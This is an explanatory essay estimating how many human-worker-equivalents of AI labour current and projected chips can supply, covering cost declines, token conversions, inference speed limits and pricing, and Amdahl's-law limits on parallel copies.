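Even if expert-level AI is scarce at first, it may not stay scarce for long. Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. For the cheapest models at each level, the price fell by a factor of five to ten a year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition, they attributed about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms. They counted the cost of all the tokens a model used, so their figures include the cost of long reasoning.

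Other estimates are higher. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the price per token was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, but this did not account for the growing number of tokens. Its figure in September 2026 was 13-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues expect better hardware and algorithms alone to keep cutting the underlying cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

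Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers, because they let the same chips do the work of more researchers. Tadepalli also warns that existing estimates of the rate of these gains differ by a factor of about ten.

Greenblatt's 20,000 human-equivalents would have to grow 50-fold to reach a million. That would take about a year and a half at 13-fold growth a year, just under three years at fourfold, and about three and a half years at the threefold rate for algorithms alone. New chips would shorten the wait, as would AI systems that sped up research on efficiency. Greenblatt thought the period of scarcity might last three months or less.

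These price falls apply to abilities that AI already has. Gundlach and colleagues found that, over the same period, the cost of running the newest models on the same tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. A developer could therefore run millions of copies at last year's level of ability but only thousands at this year's. Greenblatt points out that by the time a developer can afford a million expert-level workers, it may also have a few that are well beyond any human expert.

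## How many human workers is today's AI hardware worth?

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in October 2025, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough chips to match about 7 million human workers on the tasks that AI could do. Their 90% interval ran from 400,000 to around 300 million. They estimated how many tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day, then divided by the number of tokens that match one person's working day.

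### From chips to tokens

Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is hardware with the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. About 44% of the total, or 480,000, ran finished models, and the rest ran training and experiments.

An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at the low precision that suffices for running a model. At full speed, 480,000 of them would do about 8 × 10^25 operations a day. Epoch AI assumed that chips run at only 5% to 30% of full speed when generating text, which leaves roughly 10^25 operations a day. It guessed that GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, uses 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, each token takes 100 to 600 billion operations, so the chips could produce about 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

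The second way to estimate the number of tokens starts from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, almost six times as many as a year earlier, which suggested about 4 billion a day by September. At an average of 4,000 tokens each, 4 billion messages come to 16 trillion tokens. Software developers who pay to use the model in their own products might add another quarter, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and got a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. That is at least plausible for a company of this kind, since Google reported processing 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or a little over 30 trillion a day, though Google's figure may include text that its models took only as input.

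### From tokens to working days

A person who thinks at 380 words a minute, the speed Steinhardt used, produces about 180,000 words, or 240,000 tokens, in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

This conversion treats a token from GPT-5 as worth a token of human thought. The other conversion counts the tokens GPT-5 uses to finish a task. On the software tasks for which METR has human times, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would equal the work of 2.4 to 24 million workers. A person's thinking amounts to about 30,000 tokens an hour, so GPT-5 needed roughly 3 to 33 times as many tokens as the person did.

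Epoch AI combined the two conversions because the right conversion rate depends on the task. In translation, for example, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest. The combined estimate has a median of 7 million workers, which is near the middle of the range from METR's tasks and well below the 80 million from thinking speed.

The table shows how much each input can change the answer if the others stay fixed.

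| Input | Range in Epoch AI's estimate | Highest answer divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total hardware | 0.8 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents | 1.75 |
| Share of the chips' maximum speed achieved | 5% to 30% | 6 |
| Calculation per token | 100 to 600 billion FLOP | 6 |
| Tokens per working day | 240,000 to 8 million | 33 |

The usage figures also help constrain the second and third inputs, because they give a token total that does not depend on chip performance. No comparable data constrain the number of tokens per working day. Lee, in *AI's memory boom faces a costly reality check*, cites research in which the number of tokens varied 30-fold even between attempts by the same model at the same problem.

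### The comparison with the brain

Some earlier estimates divided the available computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain does 10^15 FLOP per second, it does 8.6 × 10^19 in a day, and OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day would match the computing power of about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and says it is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is only 70 times larger. A 500-fold gap would imply an estimate of about 50 million, which fits the "tens of millions" of digital workers in the abstract of Epoch AI's article, so the 500 may be left over from an earlier version.

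Even a factor of 70 overstates the difference, because the two methods assume different working days. The 116,000 brains run around the clock, while the 7 million workers each work eight hours a day. Over a day, the brains would therefore do the work of about 350,000 eight-hour workers, a twentieth of the 7 million.

The rest of the gap comes from how much calculation each method counts as an hour of work. At 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain does 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. GPT-5's 100,000 to 1 million tokens took between 10^16 and 6 × 10^17 FLOP. If the figure for the brain is right, GPT-5 did an hour of software work with between a 360th and a sixth of the calculation that a programmer's brain does. Nobody knows to within a factor of ten how many FLOP a brain does, and for tasks that a model has already completed, the tokens it used are better evidence of how much calculation the work takes.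 The brain comparison is more useful for tasks that no model can do yet, since there is no token count for those.

### The same calculation with newer figures

OpenAI has since disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts this to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, up from 400,000 a year earlier. By then, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, but perhaps only 12 to 16 million were running, because installing chips takes months.

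The table applies the October 2025 method to these figures. It assumes that 44% of the hardware runs finished models, as before, and that 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents running models | Tokens a day | Workers, by thinking speed | Workers, by METR's tasks | Median, scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 estimate | 480,000 | 19 trillion | 80 million | 2.4 to 24 million | 7 million |
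| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 750,000 | 30 trillion | 125 million | 3.8 to 38 million | 11 million |
| World, end of 2025 | 7 million | 280 trillion | 1.2 billion | 35 to 350 million | 100 million |

The last row describes what the world's chips could do if their owners used them as OpenAI does. Those owners instead use many of the chips to select advertisements and videos for social media feeds. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the chips then running. Epoch expected OpenAI's computing power to grow about fourfold in 2026, which would bring the median estimate for OpenAI to about 44 million by the end of the year.

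H100-equivalents also understate what the newest chips add, because they measure only arithmetic, not memory. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI's index of chip performance, one Nvidia GB300 can run eight times as many agents as the older H200, though its lead in arithmetic is much smaller. But the index estimates what the hardware could do, and in a test with the AI model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted output.

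The choice of AI model matters more than a year's growth in hardware. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* considers what would happen if all the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of total computing power at the end of 2025, ran Kimi K2.6, which uses only 32 billion parameters per token. The chips could produce about 20 billion tokens a second, according to Epoch AI's announcement, as reposted on Backlist. That is 1.7 quadrillion a day, six times the world total in the table, from a similar amount of computing power. Part of the difference comes from the smaller model, and part from assuming that every chip is busy with short requests. At METR's rates for GPT-5, that many tokens a day would equal the work of 200 million to 2 billion people, but a weaker model may need more tokens for the same work or fail at it.

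Newer token figures are harder to convert into work. The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed in November 2026 that its agent application was using about 92 trillion tokens a day. That is about 60 million tokens per daily user, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek's AI agent platform hits 1.54 million daily users*. If one worker's day equals 240,000 tokens, each user would have the help of 250 full-time workers.

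Most of these tokens are probably text that the agents have already read. At each step an agent rereads the whole record of its work so far, and the operator counts it all again. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that such repeats made up more than 85% of the tokens agents used on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. If the same share applied to DeepSeek, each user would have about 9 million new tokens. At METR's rates that is 1 to 11 working days, depending on whether an hour's work takes a million tokens or 100,000.

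### Other estimates

caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, converts chips to workers through money. Work that would take people 13 hours cost about $80 at the prices AI companies charged, or $6 an hour. That was the price of renting an H100 for half an hour, so each H100 could do two hours of human work per hour. Nvidia's 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 would then supply the work of 8 million people, which the post compares with about a billion knowledge workers worldwide. Since chips do not stop after eight hours, the fairer figure is 24 million people. This comes to 6 workers per chip, against 15 in Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, so the two agree to within a factor of three. They are not fully independent, because both rely on METR's tasks.

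01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) puts the world total at 6.8 million workers based on the number of chips, 8 million based on AI companies' revenue and 15.4 million based on electricity. These totals are close to one another but about a tenth of the 100 million in the table, even though they cover a similar stock of hardware.

Epoch AI itself took a different approach in October 2026. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises an estimate of how many agents could run at once on the chips produced from 2025 through 2027. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, limits how many chips manufacturers can make, so the estimate starts from expected memory shipments, works out how many GB300s these would equip, and multiplies by the number of agents each GB300 can run. For leading models,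 the result is about 30 to 170 million agents. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, the same as 4.2 employees working 40 hours each. Together, the agents would match the hours of about 140 to 700 million people, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

The choice of model again makes the largest difference. The same chips could run 30 to 60 million agents with Claude Fable 5 or 1.9 billion with the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. This method also doesn't require an estimate of how many tokens an hour of work takes, because it counts every hour an agent runs as an hour of work, whatever the agent gets done. An agent that spends a night on a wrong approach therefore counts as much as one that finishes a week's work in the same time. Li and Bye note that agents can work much faster than people and that the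 quality of their work varies.

### What an hour of AI work costs

In October 2025, GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens. If an hour's work takes 100,000 to 1 million tokens, it cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5, while Epoch AI put a software engineer's pay at $50 to $100 an hour. In a METR analysis that caseymilkweed quotes, more than 80% of the AI's successful attempts cost less than a tenth of what an engineer would have, based on a wage of $143.61 an hour, the average for a mid-level engineer at Google.

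Li and Bye's estimate implies a more recent price for the best models. They calculate that AI companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year if a fifth of the chips served paying customers at October 2026 prices. If this calculation refers to the 30 to 60 million agents running Claude Fable 5, a fifth of them is 6 to 12 million, each running 8,760 hours a year. The price is then about $50 an hour per agent.

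At human speed, such an agent would cost as much as an engineer at the bottom of Epoch AI's range. But agents usually work several times faster. At five times human speed, work that takes a human an hour would cost $10. This is the top of the 2025 range, although the newer model can do much harder work.

Work that GPT-5 could do has probably become much cheaper. Stewart reports that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls 13-fold each year. At that rate, an hour of work that cost $1 to $10 in October 2025 would have cost 8 to 77 cents a year later.

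These prices leave out failed attempts and the time people spend finding them. Suppose an engineer earns $75 an hour and the AI charges $10 to attempt an hour-long task. Half its attempts succeed, and the engineer needs 15 minutes to check each one. A finished task then takes two attempts on average and costs $57.50, of which $37.50 is the engineer's time. If the AI's price fell to $1 per attempt, the task would still cost $39.50. For this reason, Lee argues that customers buy completed tasks rather than tokens, and that the figure to watch is the full cost of hardware and electricity per task the AI completes.

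### Do worker counts mislead?

Epoch AI writes that the headline estimate of 7 million digital workers "doesn't mean that OpenAI could do the jobs of 7 million human employees today", because AI cannot fully substitute for people. The count leaves out tasks that current models cannot do, however much computing power they use.

A job usually mixes tasks AI can do with tasks it can't. Suppose AI can do only a quarter of the work in an accounting office, such as matching invoices to payments. Seven million worker-equivalents could then take over a quarter of the work of 28 million accountants. AI couldn't do any accountant's whole job, and whether any accountants lost their jobs would depend on what their employers did with the time saved. The headcount would also be 7 million if AI could do all the work of 7 million people and none of anyone else's, but the effect on employment would be very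 different.

The count can also grow while the range of tasks stays the same. If OpenAI doubled its chips and changed nothing else, it would have 14 million digital workers with the same gaps in their abilities. By Epoch AI's estimates, the world had enough hardware in November 2026 for tens of millions of digital workers. That month, Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee.

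Some of the confusion comes from Epoch AI's presentation. The word "workers" suggests whole people with whole jobs, and the subtitle of Li and Bye's article compares the number of AI agents directly with the number of workers in the United States. The abstract of Epoch AI's OpenAI article states the main limit, that the workers can do only a narrow set of tasks, in the same sentence as the number. But a headline can easily repeat the number without that limit. A phrase such as "7 million workers' worth of the software tasks that GPT-5 can do" would be clumsier, but few readers would take it for a forecast of unemployment. The method is sound as long as the list of tasks accompanies the number.

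With that condition, the number is useful as an upper limit. caseymilkweed uses it to explain why capable AI had not yet had a larger economic effect. Even if models could have done every office job, the chips of the time could have done the work of only about 1% of the world's knowledge workers, or 2% to 3% if each person is counted as working eight hours a day. caseymilkweed expected the share to reach 100% in 2027 if costs kept falling tenfold a year. Li and Bye's estimate for chips made through 2027 comes to 14% to 70% with leading models and far more than 100% with cheap ones, so a shortage of chips will soon be a much weaker explanation for a small economic effect.

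A number of digital workers that is small relative to the whole economy can still be large relative to a single profession. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 10,000 people in total. Seven million digital workers would outnumber them 700 to one. If AI could do most of those employees' work, the chips of 2025 would already have been more than enough to replace their labor.

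Comparisons over time are safer than any single total, because an error in the number of tokens per working day changes every year's total by the same factor. OpenAI's hardware grew about 17-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. For a fixed model and a fixed set of tasks, the number of workers it could supply grew by roughly the same factor, whether the true figure for 2025 was 1 million or 100 million.

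Investors can also use the count to check whether anyone will pay for all this capacity. Li and Bye project that the leading developers will be earning about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if their revenue keeps growing fivefold annually. That is well below the $2.6 to $5.3 trillion they would earn by selling a fifth of the capacity at October 2026 prices. Unless demand grows faster than it has so far, the companies will have to cut their prices or leave many of the agents without paying work.

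## How fast can one copy work, and what does extra speed cost?

More chips let a developer run more copies, but how soon any one answer arrives depends on how fast a single copy works. This speed is usually measured in tokens written per second. A person who types quickly produces about one word a second, or 1.3 tokens. People read about 300 words a minute, or 6.7 tokens a second. Steinhardt puts the speed of human thought at 380 words a minute, or 8.4 tokens a second.

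In April 2023, Steinhardt's tests put GPT-4 at 8.2 tokens a second, almost exactly the speed of thought. Several models in 2026 were much faster. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 tokens a second for Claude Opus 5. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at 222. Edwards's *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (2026) reports 68.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 2.5 times that in its fast mode. It also reports more than 1,000 for an OpenAI coding model that runs on chips from Cerebras. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced up to 750 for GPT-5.6 Sol, also on Cerebras chips.

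| Model | Tokens a second | Multiple of thinking speed | Multiple of typing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 8.2 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.8 | 6 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | 170 | 20 | 130 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 222 | 26 | 170 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 90 | 560 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | 120 | 750 |

The middle of the table matches Amodei's "10 to 100 times human speed" if the comparison is with human thinking. But models often need more tokens than a person does. At 52.8 tokens a second, writing the 100,000 to 1 million tokens that GPT-5 used for an hour's software work would take half an hour to five hours. METR's agents usually finish several times faster than people, so they probably read many of those tokens instead of writing them. Reading is faster because a model can process all of an existing text at once.

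### What limits the speed of a copy

AI is not millions of times faster than people, even though a graphics chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second and a synapse in the brain typically fires only 1 to 100 times. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains that one tick is far too short for a useful piece of the model's work. The basic operation is multiplying two large grids of numbers, called matrices, and on an A100 a multiplication that makes good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds. A model with 100 layers needs about 200 of these in sequence for each token, so each token takes 20 milliseconds, which gives 50 tokens a second. The chip can work on many users' tokens in those 20 milliseconds, but it can't start a user's next token until it has finished the one before.

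The other limit is the time it takes to reread the model's parameters for each token. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI worked out the consequences in *Inference economics of language models* (2025). In the simplest case, with short texts and one chip,

time per token = max(pN / B, 2Nb / C)

where N is the number of parameters, p the bytes that store each one, B the bytes the chip can read per second, C the operations it can do per second, and b the number of users it serves together. The first term is reading time and the second is arithmetic. The chip does both at once, so the slower one sets the pace.

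An H100 can read 3.3 trillion bytes and do 2,000 trillion operations a second. If it runs a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each, reading the parameters takes 21 milliseconds, so no user can get more than 47 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one user takes only 0.07 milliseconds, so the chip can serve about 300 users as quickly as one, at a three-hundredth of the cost per token. Beyond 300, each extra user slows all the others.

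With long texts the slowdown starts much sooner, because the chip must also read stored results for everything in each user's text so far. The model Mistral Large 2 takes up 244 billion bytes, and a text of 100,000 tokens adds 36 billion for each user. The chip therefore reads 280 billion bytes to produce a token for one user, and 964 billion to produce one for each of 20 users. Each of the 20 gets tokens 3.4 times more slowly than a lone user would, but together they get 5.8 times as many per second.

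An operator can speed up a copy by dividing the model among several chips, so that each chip reads only its share. The chips must combine their results about four times in every layer, and each exchange takes time no matter how small the message is. In Erdil's simplified model, Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, runs fastest on 26 H100s, at 234 tokens a second. On 100 chips it would spend less time reading but much more time on exchanges, and by the same formula its speed would fall to about 160 tokens a second.

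Erdil concludes that for short texts these delays matter more than memory. Doubling memory speed alone would cut the time per token by 20% or less. Larger models are also slower. A conventional model with four times as many parameters runs at about half the speed.

Operators can partly avoid the one-token-at-a-time limit with speculative decoding. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. With drafts of five tokens and an 80% chance of accepting each, one pass yields between three and four tokens on average. Erdil estimates that, after accounting for drafting time, the method can double the speed at the same cost per token.

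Much faster hardware is possible in principle. In a comment on the post about clock speeds, an engineer who works on AI chips wrote that a machine with a separate circuit for every connection in a model could run about a million times faster than the brain. It would need roughly 2,400 times the hardware that OpenAI was rumoured to use for one copy of GPT-4. The post's author called this speculative, because each layer still needs the previous layer's output and signals take time to cross so much hardware.

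### Trading copies for speed

Steinhardt's rule is that an operator can make a copy k² times as fast by accepting a k-fold loss of total output. This is possible because a matrix multiplication can be divided along three dimensions, while each matrix has only two. Halving all three dimensions spreads the work over eight chips but only doubles the total data they must read and send. Each chip handles a quarter of the original data, so the eight chips run one copy four times as fast. Their total output is half what they would produce by running eight separate copies.

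Steinhardt's forecast of 1.8 million years of thinking is equivalent to 1.8 million copies running at five times human speed for 2.4 months. With k = 5, the rule gives:

- Speed: 5 × 5² = 125 times human speed
- Copies: 1,800,000 / 5³ = 14,400
- Total output: 14,400 × 125 = 1.8 million human-equivalents, a fifth of the original 9 million

At 125 times human speed, a copy does a year's thinking in 2.9 days, so the 14,400 copies would do 14,400 person-years of work in that time. Those years are worked around the clock, so they equal about 63,000 years of ordinary employment.

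Steinhardt estimates that the copies could do 360,000 person-years of work in three days. That estimate divides the number of copies by five, but under the rule, total output falls by a factor of five. Since each copy now does 25 times as much, the number of copies must fall by a factor of 5 × 25, or 125. Running 360,000 copies at 125 times human speed would take 25 times the hardware. The original hardware would need the full 2.4 months, about 25 times as long, to do 360,000 person-years of work.

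Steinhardt expected the rule to work for speed-ups of 100-fold or more. Erdil found that on Nvidia hardware, delays between chips make it fail at much smaller speed-ups. His fuller model gives maximum speeds of 106 to 215 tokens a second for five large language models on H100s, or 13 to 26 times human thinking speed. Reaching 125 times human thinking speed would take more than 1,000 tokens a second.

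Speed also becomes very expensive near the maximum. If H100s rent for $2 an hour, Llama 3.1 405B costs $1.31 per million tokens at 61 tokens a second, with eight chips serving 58 users. Reaching its maximum of 122 tokens a second takes 48 chips serving a single user, which costs about $220 per million. Doubling the speed therefore multiplies the cost by about 170, compared with 1.4 under Steinhardt's rule. An operator would normally run the model well below its maximum speed.

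### What companies charge for speed

AI companies began selling faster versions of their best models in 2026. In February, Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that was 2.5 times as fast, as Willison (2026) noted in *Claude*. By November the premium had fallen. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same model at $40 per million output tokens at standard speed and $80 at up to 2.5 times that speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* explains that the model writes faster but doesn't start sooner.

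OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same two prices for GPT-6.2 Astra and a third for Ultrafast, which is $120 until the end of February 2027 and $240 after that. Customers who can wait pay less. The batch price is $20, and OpenAI takes 30% off the standard price for eligible background work if the customer gives it two hours to finish, or 40% off for eight hours.

For a 2.5-fold speed-up, Steinhardt's rule predicts 1.6 times the normal price, and both companies charge twice the normal price. Ultrafast ran GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times as fast as normal. If it does the same for GPT-6.2 Astra, the rule predicts 3.7 times the normal price, which lies between the temporary threefold premium and the later sixfold one. These prices support the rule only roughly, because they include profit margins and Ultrafast uses different hardware.

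A Cerebras chip is the size of a plate and keeps its data next to the circuits that use it. According to AI 2027, the current version reads memory about 5,800 times as fast as an H100 and costs $2 to $3 million. But the chip holds only 44 billion bytes, about half as much as an H100, so a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would need at least 23 chips.

At the later Ultrafast price, a fixed budget buys a sixth as many tokens. If each copy writes 14 times as fast, the budget can keep only 1/84 as many copies running. A company that could afford 8,400 copies at standard speed could run 100 fast ones, which would do a sixth as much work in total. The extra speed is poor value for a million separate credit reports, but it may be well worth the price when a payment system has just failed and someone needs to find the fault.

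### AI 2027's forecast of copies and speed

AI 2027 forecasts that at the end of 2027, a million copies will run at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of a leading company's computing power. It counts human thinking as 10 words a second, so each copy would write 500 words, or 670 tokens, a second.

The forecast assumes that the company has about 15 million H100-equivalents by then. It also assumes that the company uses 10,000 new chips for automated research, designed in-house for running models and able to read memory 200 times as fast as an H100. Finally, it assumes that AI speeds up research so much that the best model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming far more capable. If the model stayed at 10 trillion parameters, the same chips would support far fewer copies at that speed.

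The detailed table behind the forecast gives lower figures, with 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens a second in the last quarter of 2027. That is about 32 times human speed, for a total of 19 million human-equivalents instead of 50 million. The table averages over three months of rapid growth, which may explain part of the difference.

AI 2027 also calculates two extremes for 1,000 of the new chips running a 10-trillion-parameter model. With a full set of parameters on each chip, the chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. Spreading the parameters over groups of ten chips, with only ten copies per group, would give 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but total output would fall about 15-fold, more than the 5.5-fold loss implied by Steinhardt's rule.

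Even this may be optimistic, because the second figure assumes no delay between the ten chips. The model in the example has 250 layers, with two exchanges between chips per layer, so each exchange would have to take less than 1.5 microseconds to reach that figure. Erdil puts the minimum on H100s at about 7 microseconds. The in-house chips would need much faster connections, or the operator would have to use methods such as speculative decoding.

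In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol ran at 750 tokens a second, faster than the 670 that AI 2027 forecasts, though it was a much less capable model than the one in the forecast. The forecast number of copies is further off. OpenAI introduced Ultrafast as a limited preview and planned to expand access as capacity grew.

### Why faster writing does not finish a job as much sooner

Cerebras rated GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast as 11 times faster than Claude Fable 5, according to tbreak. In the same company's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, in about 11 hours, while Claude Fable 5 took about 78 hours, or seven times as long. One possible reason for the difference between the two ratios is that models write different amounts. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* therefore reports time per task separately from tokens per second.

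Agents also spend time waiting for tools. Suppose an agent writes code for 40 minutes and waits 20 minutes for the tests to run. If it wrote 14 times as fast, the writing would take 3 minutes and the tests would still take 20, so the whole job would take 23 minutes and be 2.6 times as fast. If half of all attempts failed and the agent had to start again, the job would take two attempts on average, or 46 minutes. Because of such waits, Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* tests hardware by replaying real coding sessions, including their tool delays, and measures how many agents a system can run at a given speed.

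Experiments add longer waits. OpenAI's researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning. OpenAI expects Ultrafast to allow several rounds within a working day. That would be a large gain, but probably well short of 14-fold, since the experiments themselves need time on the company's chips. The engineer who imagined a million-fold speed-up similarly argued that research and development would run into the limits of the physical world at far lower speeds.

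The need for human feedback may limit copies' speed the most. Steinhardt guessed that a model in 2030 could work for several human-equivalent days before it needed feedback. If that means three eight-hour days, a copy working at 125 times human speed would need feedback every 12 minutes, and 14,400 copies would need it 75,000 times an hour. If each reply took ten minutes, 12,500 people would have to work at once, and three times as many would be needed to cover all 24 hours in eight-hour shifts.

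### Working round the clock

A copy that runs day and night gets three times as much done in a day as an employee who works eight hours at the same speed. Over a year, with weekends and holidays, it gets about 4.4 times as much done. Working around the clock shortens only long jobs. If a job takes 24 hours of work and starts at nine on Monday morning, an employee finishes at the end of Wednesday and a copy finishes at nine on Tuesday morning. A one-hour repair that starts during office hours takes an hour either way. An employer can get the same advantage by having three people work in shifts, as long as each can easily take over from the last.

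Claims about AI speed often combine faster work with longer working hours. A month of ordinary employment is about 167 hours of work. An AI that finishes it in 24 hours is working at about seven times human speed, although a manager comparing calendar dates will see a month's work done in a day.

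## Which jobs finish sooner when more copies are added?

Extra copies shorten a job only if they can work on different parts of it at the same time. Computer designers faced this limit in the 1960s, when some of them proposed building faster machines out of many processors. Gene Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued for single processors instead, because part of a large calculation does not divide. The resulting rule, Amdahl's law, is

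speed-up = 1 / (s + p/n)

where s is the share of the original time that goes to steps in a fixed order, p is the share that workers can divide, and n is the number of workers. If s is 10%, ten workers finish 5.3 times sooner and 1,000 workers finish 9.9 times sooner. No number of workers can finish ten times sooner.

### Speed, number and waiting

An AI workforce needs two additions to the formula, because copies can run faster than people and because some jobs involve waiting for the outside world:

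time = (serial part + parallel part ÷ n) ÷ v + waiting

Here v is the speed of each copy as a multiple of human speed. Neither n nor v affects the waiting.

Suppose a company wants to know why its batteries fail in cold weather, and one engineer would need 100 days to find out. The engineer would spend 8 days on thinking that has to be done in order, such as choosing which explanation to test next. Reading test records, a task that many workers could split, would take 72 days. The engineer would spend the remaining 20 days waiting for batteries to age in a freezer.

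| Workers | Thinking in order | Thinking that divides | Waiting | Total | Times sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, at human speed | 8 days | 72 days | 20 days | 100 days | 1 |
| Ten, at human speed | 8 days | 7.2 days | 20 days | 35.2 days | 2.8 |
| 100, at human speed | 8 days | 17 hours | 20 days | 28.7 days | 3.5 |
| A million, at human speed | 8 days | 6 seconds | 20 days | 28 days | 3.6 |
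| One, at 50 times human speed | 4 hours | 1.4 days | 20 days | 21.6 days | 4.6 |
| A million, at 50 times human speed | 4 hours | Under a second | 20 days | 20.2 days | 5.0 |

The first 100 copies save 71 days on this job, and the next 999,900 save another 17 hours. A single fast copy can finish sooner than a million slow ones because speed shortens both the thinking that can be divided among copies and the thinking that can't. One copy at ten times human speed would finish in 28 days, and no number of copies at human speed could finish sooner.

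Once the company has a million fast copies, the freezer test takes up almost all the remaining time. Making the copies infinitely fast would save only another four hours, while shortening the test from 20 days to ten would nearly halve the total.

Copies can sometimes reduce waiting by planning ahead. Suppose the 20 days consist of ten two-day tests, each with two possible results, and each result determines which test the engineer runs next. A large workforce could work out every test that might be needed and start them all on the first day. That would take 1,023 tests instead of ten, but the waiting would fall to two days. This works only if the copies can foresee which test would follow each result, and if the company has enough freezers to run all the tests at once.

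Amdahl's law also assumes the job stays the same size. People with more processors often take on a larger problem instead of finishing the same one sooner. In the 72 days one engineer spends reading, a million copies could do almost 200,000 years of reading. They might compare every battery the company has ever made, which could improve the answer without producing it any sooner.

### The cost of coordination

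Dividing a job can also create work. Amdahl gave the example of a calculation on a grid of points that sweeps first along one axis and then along another. Processors arranged to match the grid have to rearrange all the points in storage between sweeps.

Human teams have a similar problem. Fred Brooks, who had managed development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The experienced programmers have to stop work to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. A team of n workers has n(n−1)/2 possible links between its members, which is 45 for ten workers, 4,950 for 100 and about 500 billion for a million.

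Suppose a project consists of 1,000 hours of work that divides perfectly, but each worker has to spend an hour with every other worker. With n workers, the project takes 1000/n + (n − 1) hours. A team of 32 finishes in about 62 hours and a team of 100 in 109. A team of 1,000 takes 1,000 hours, as long as one person alone.

Copies of an AI would avoid some of these problems. They need almost no training if they start from the saved state of a copy that has already worked on the project. Misunderstandings should also be rarer, because copies of one model use words the same way. A copy can still leave out information its reader needs.

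Meetings are harder to eliminate. A shared memory lets every copy look up what the others have written, but reading takes time. If a million copies each wrote a 1,000-token note every hour, a copy would have to read a billion tokens an hour to keep up with all of them. If each exchange in the 1,000-hour project took a minute instead of an hour, the best team would have about 245 members and finish in eight hours. That team is only about eight times as large as before, although each exchange is 60 times faster.

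A hierarchy needs far fewer links. If every coordinator directs ten others, six levels below the top reach a million workers with about 1.1 million links. But coordinators know most of the work only from summaries. If a copy finds that a measuring instrument is faulty and its coordinator leaves that out of the summary, copies in other branches will go on using the instrument's results.

### Duplicated research

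Researchers can also waste effort by making the same discovery twice. Economists allow for this with an exponent in a model of technological progress that goes back to Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

where A is the level of technology, I is the amount of research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The parallelisation exponent, λ, measures how much progress speeds up when more people do research at the same moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, each added researcher contributes less than the one before.

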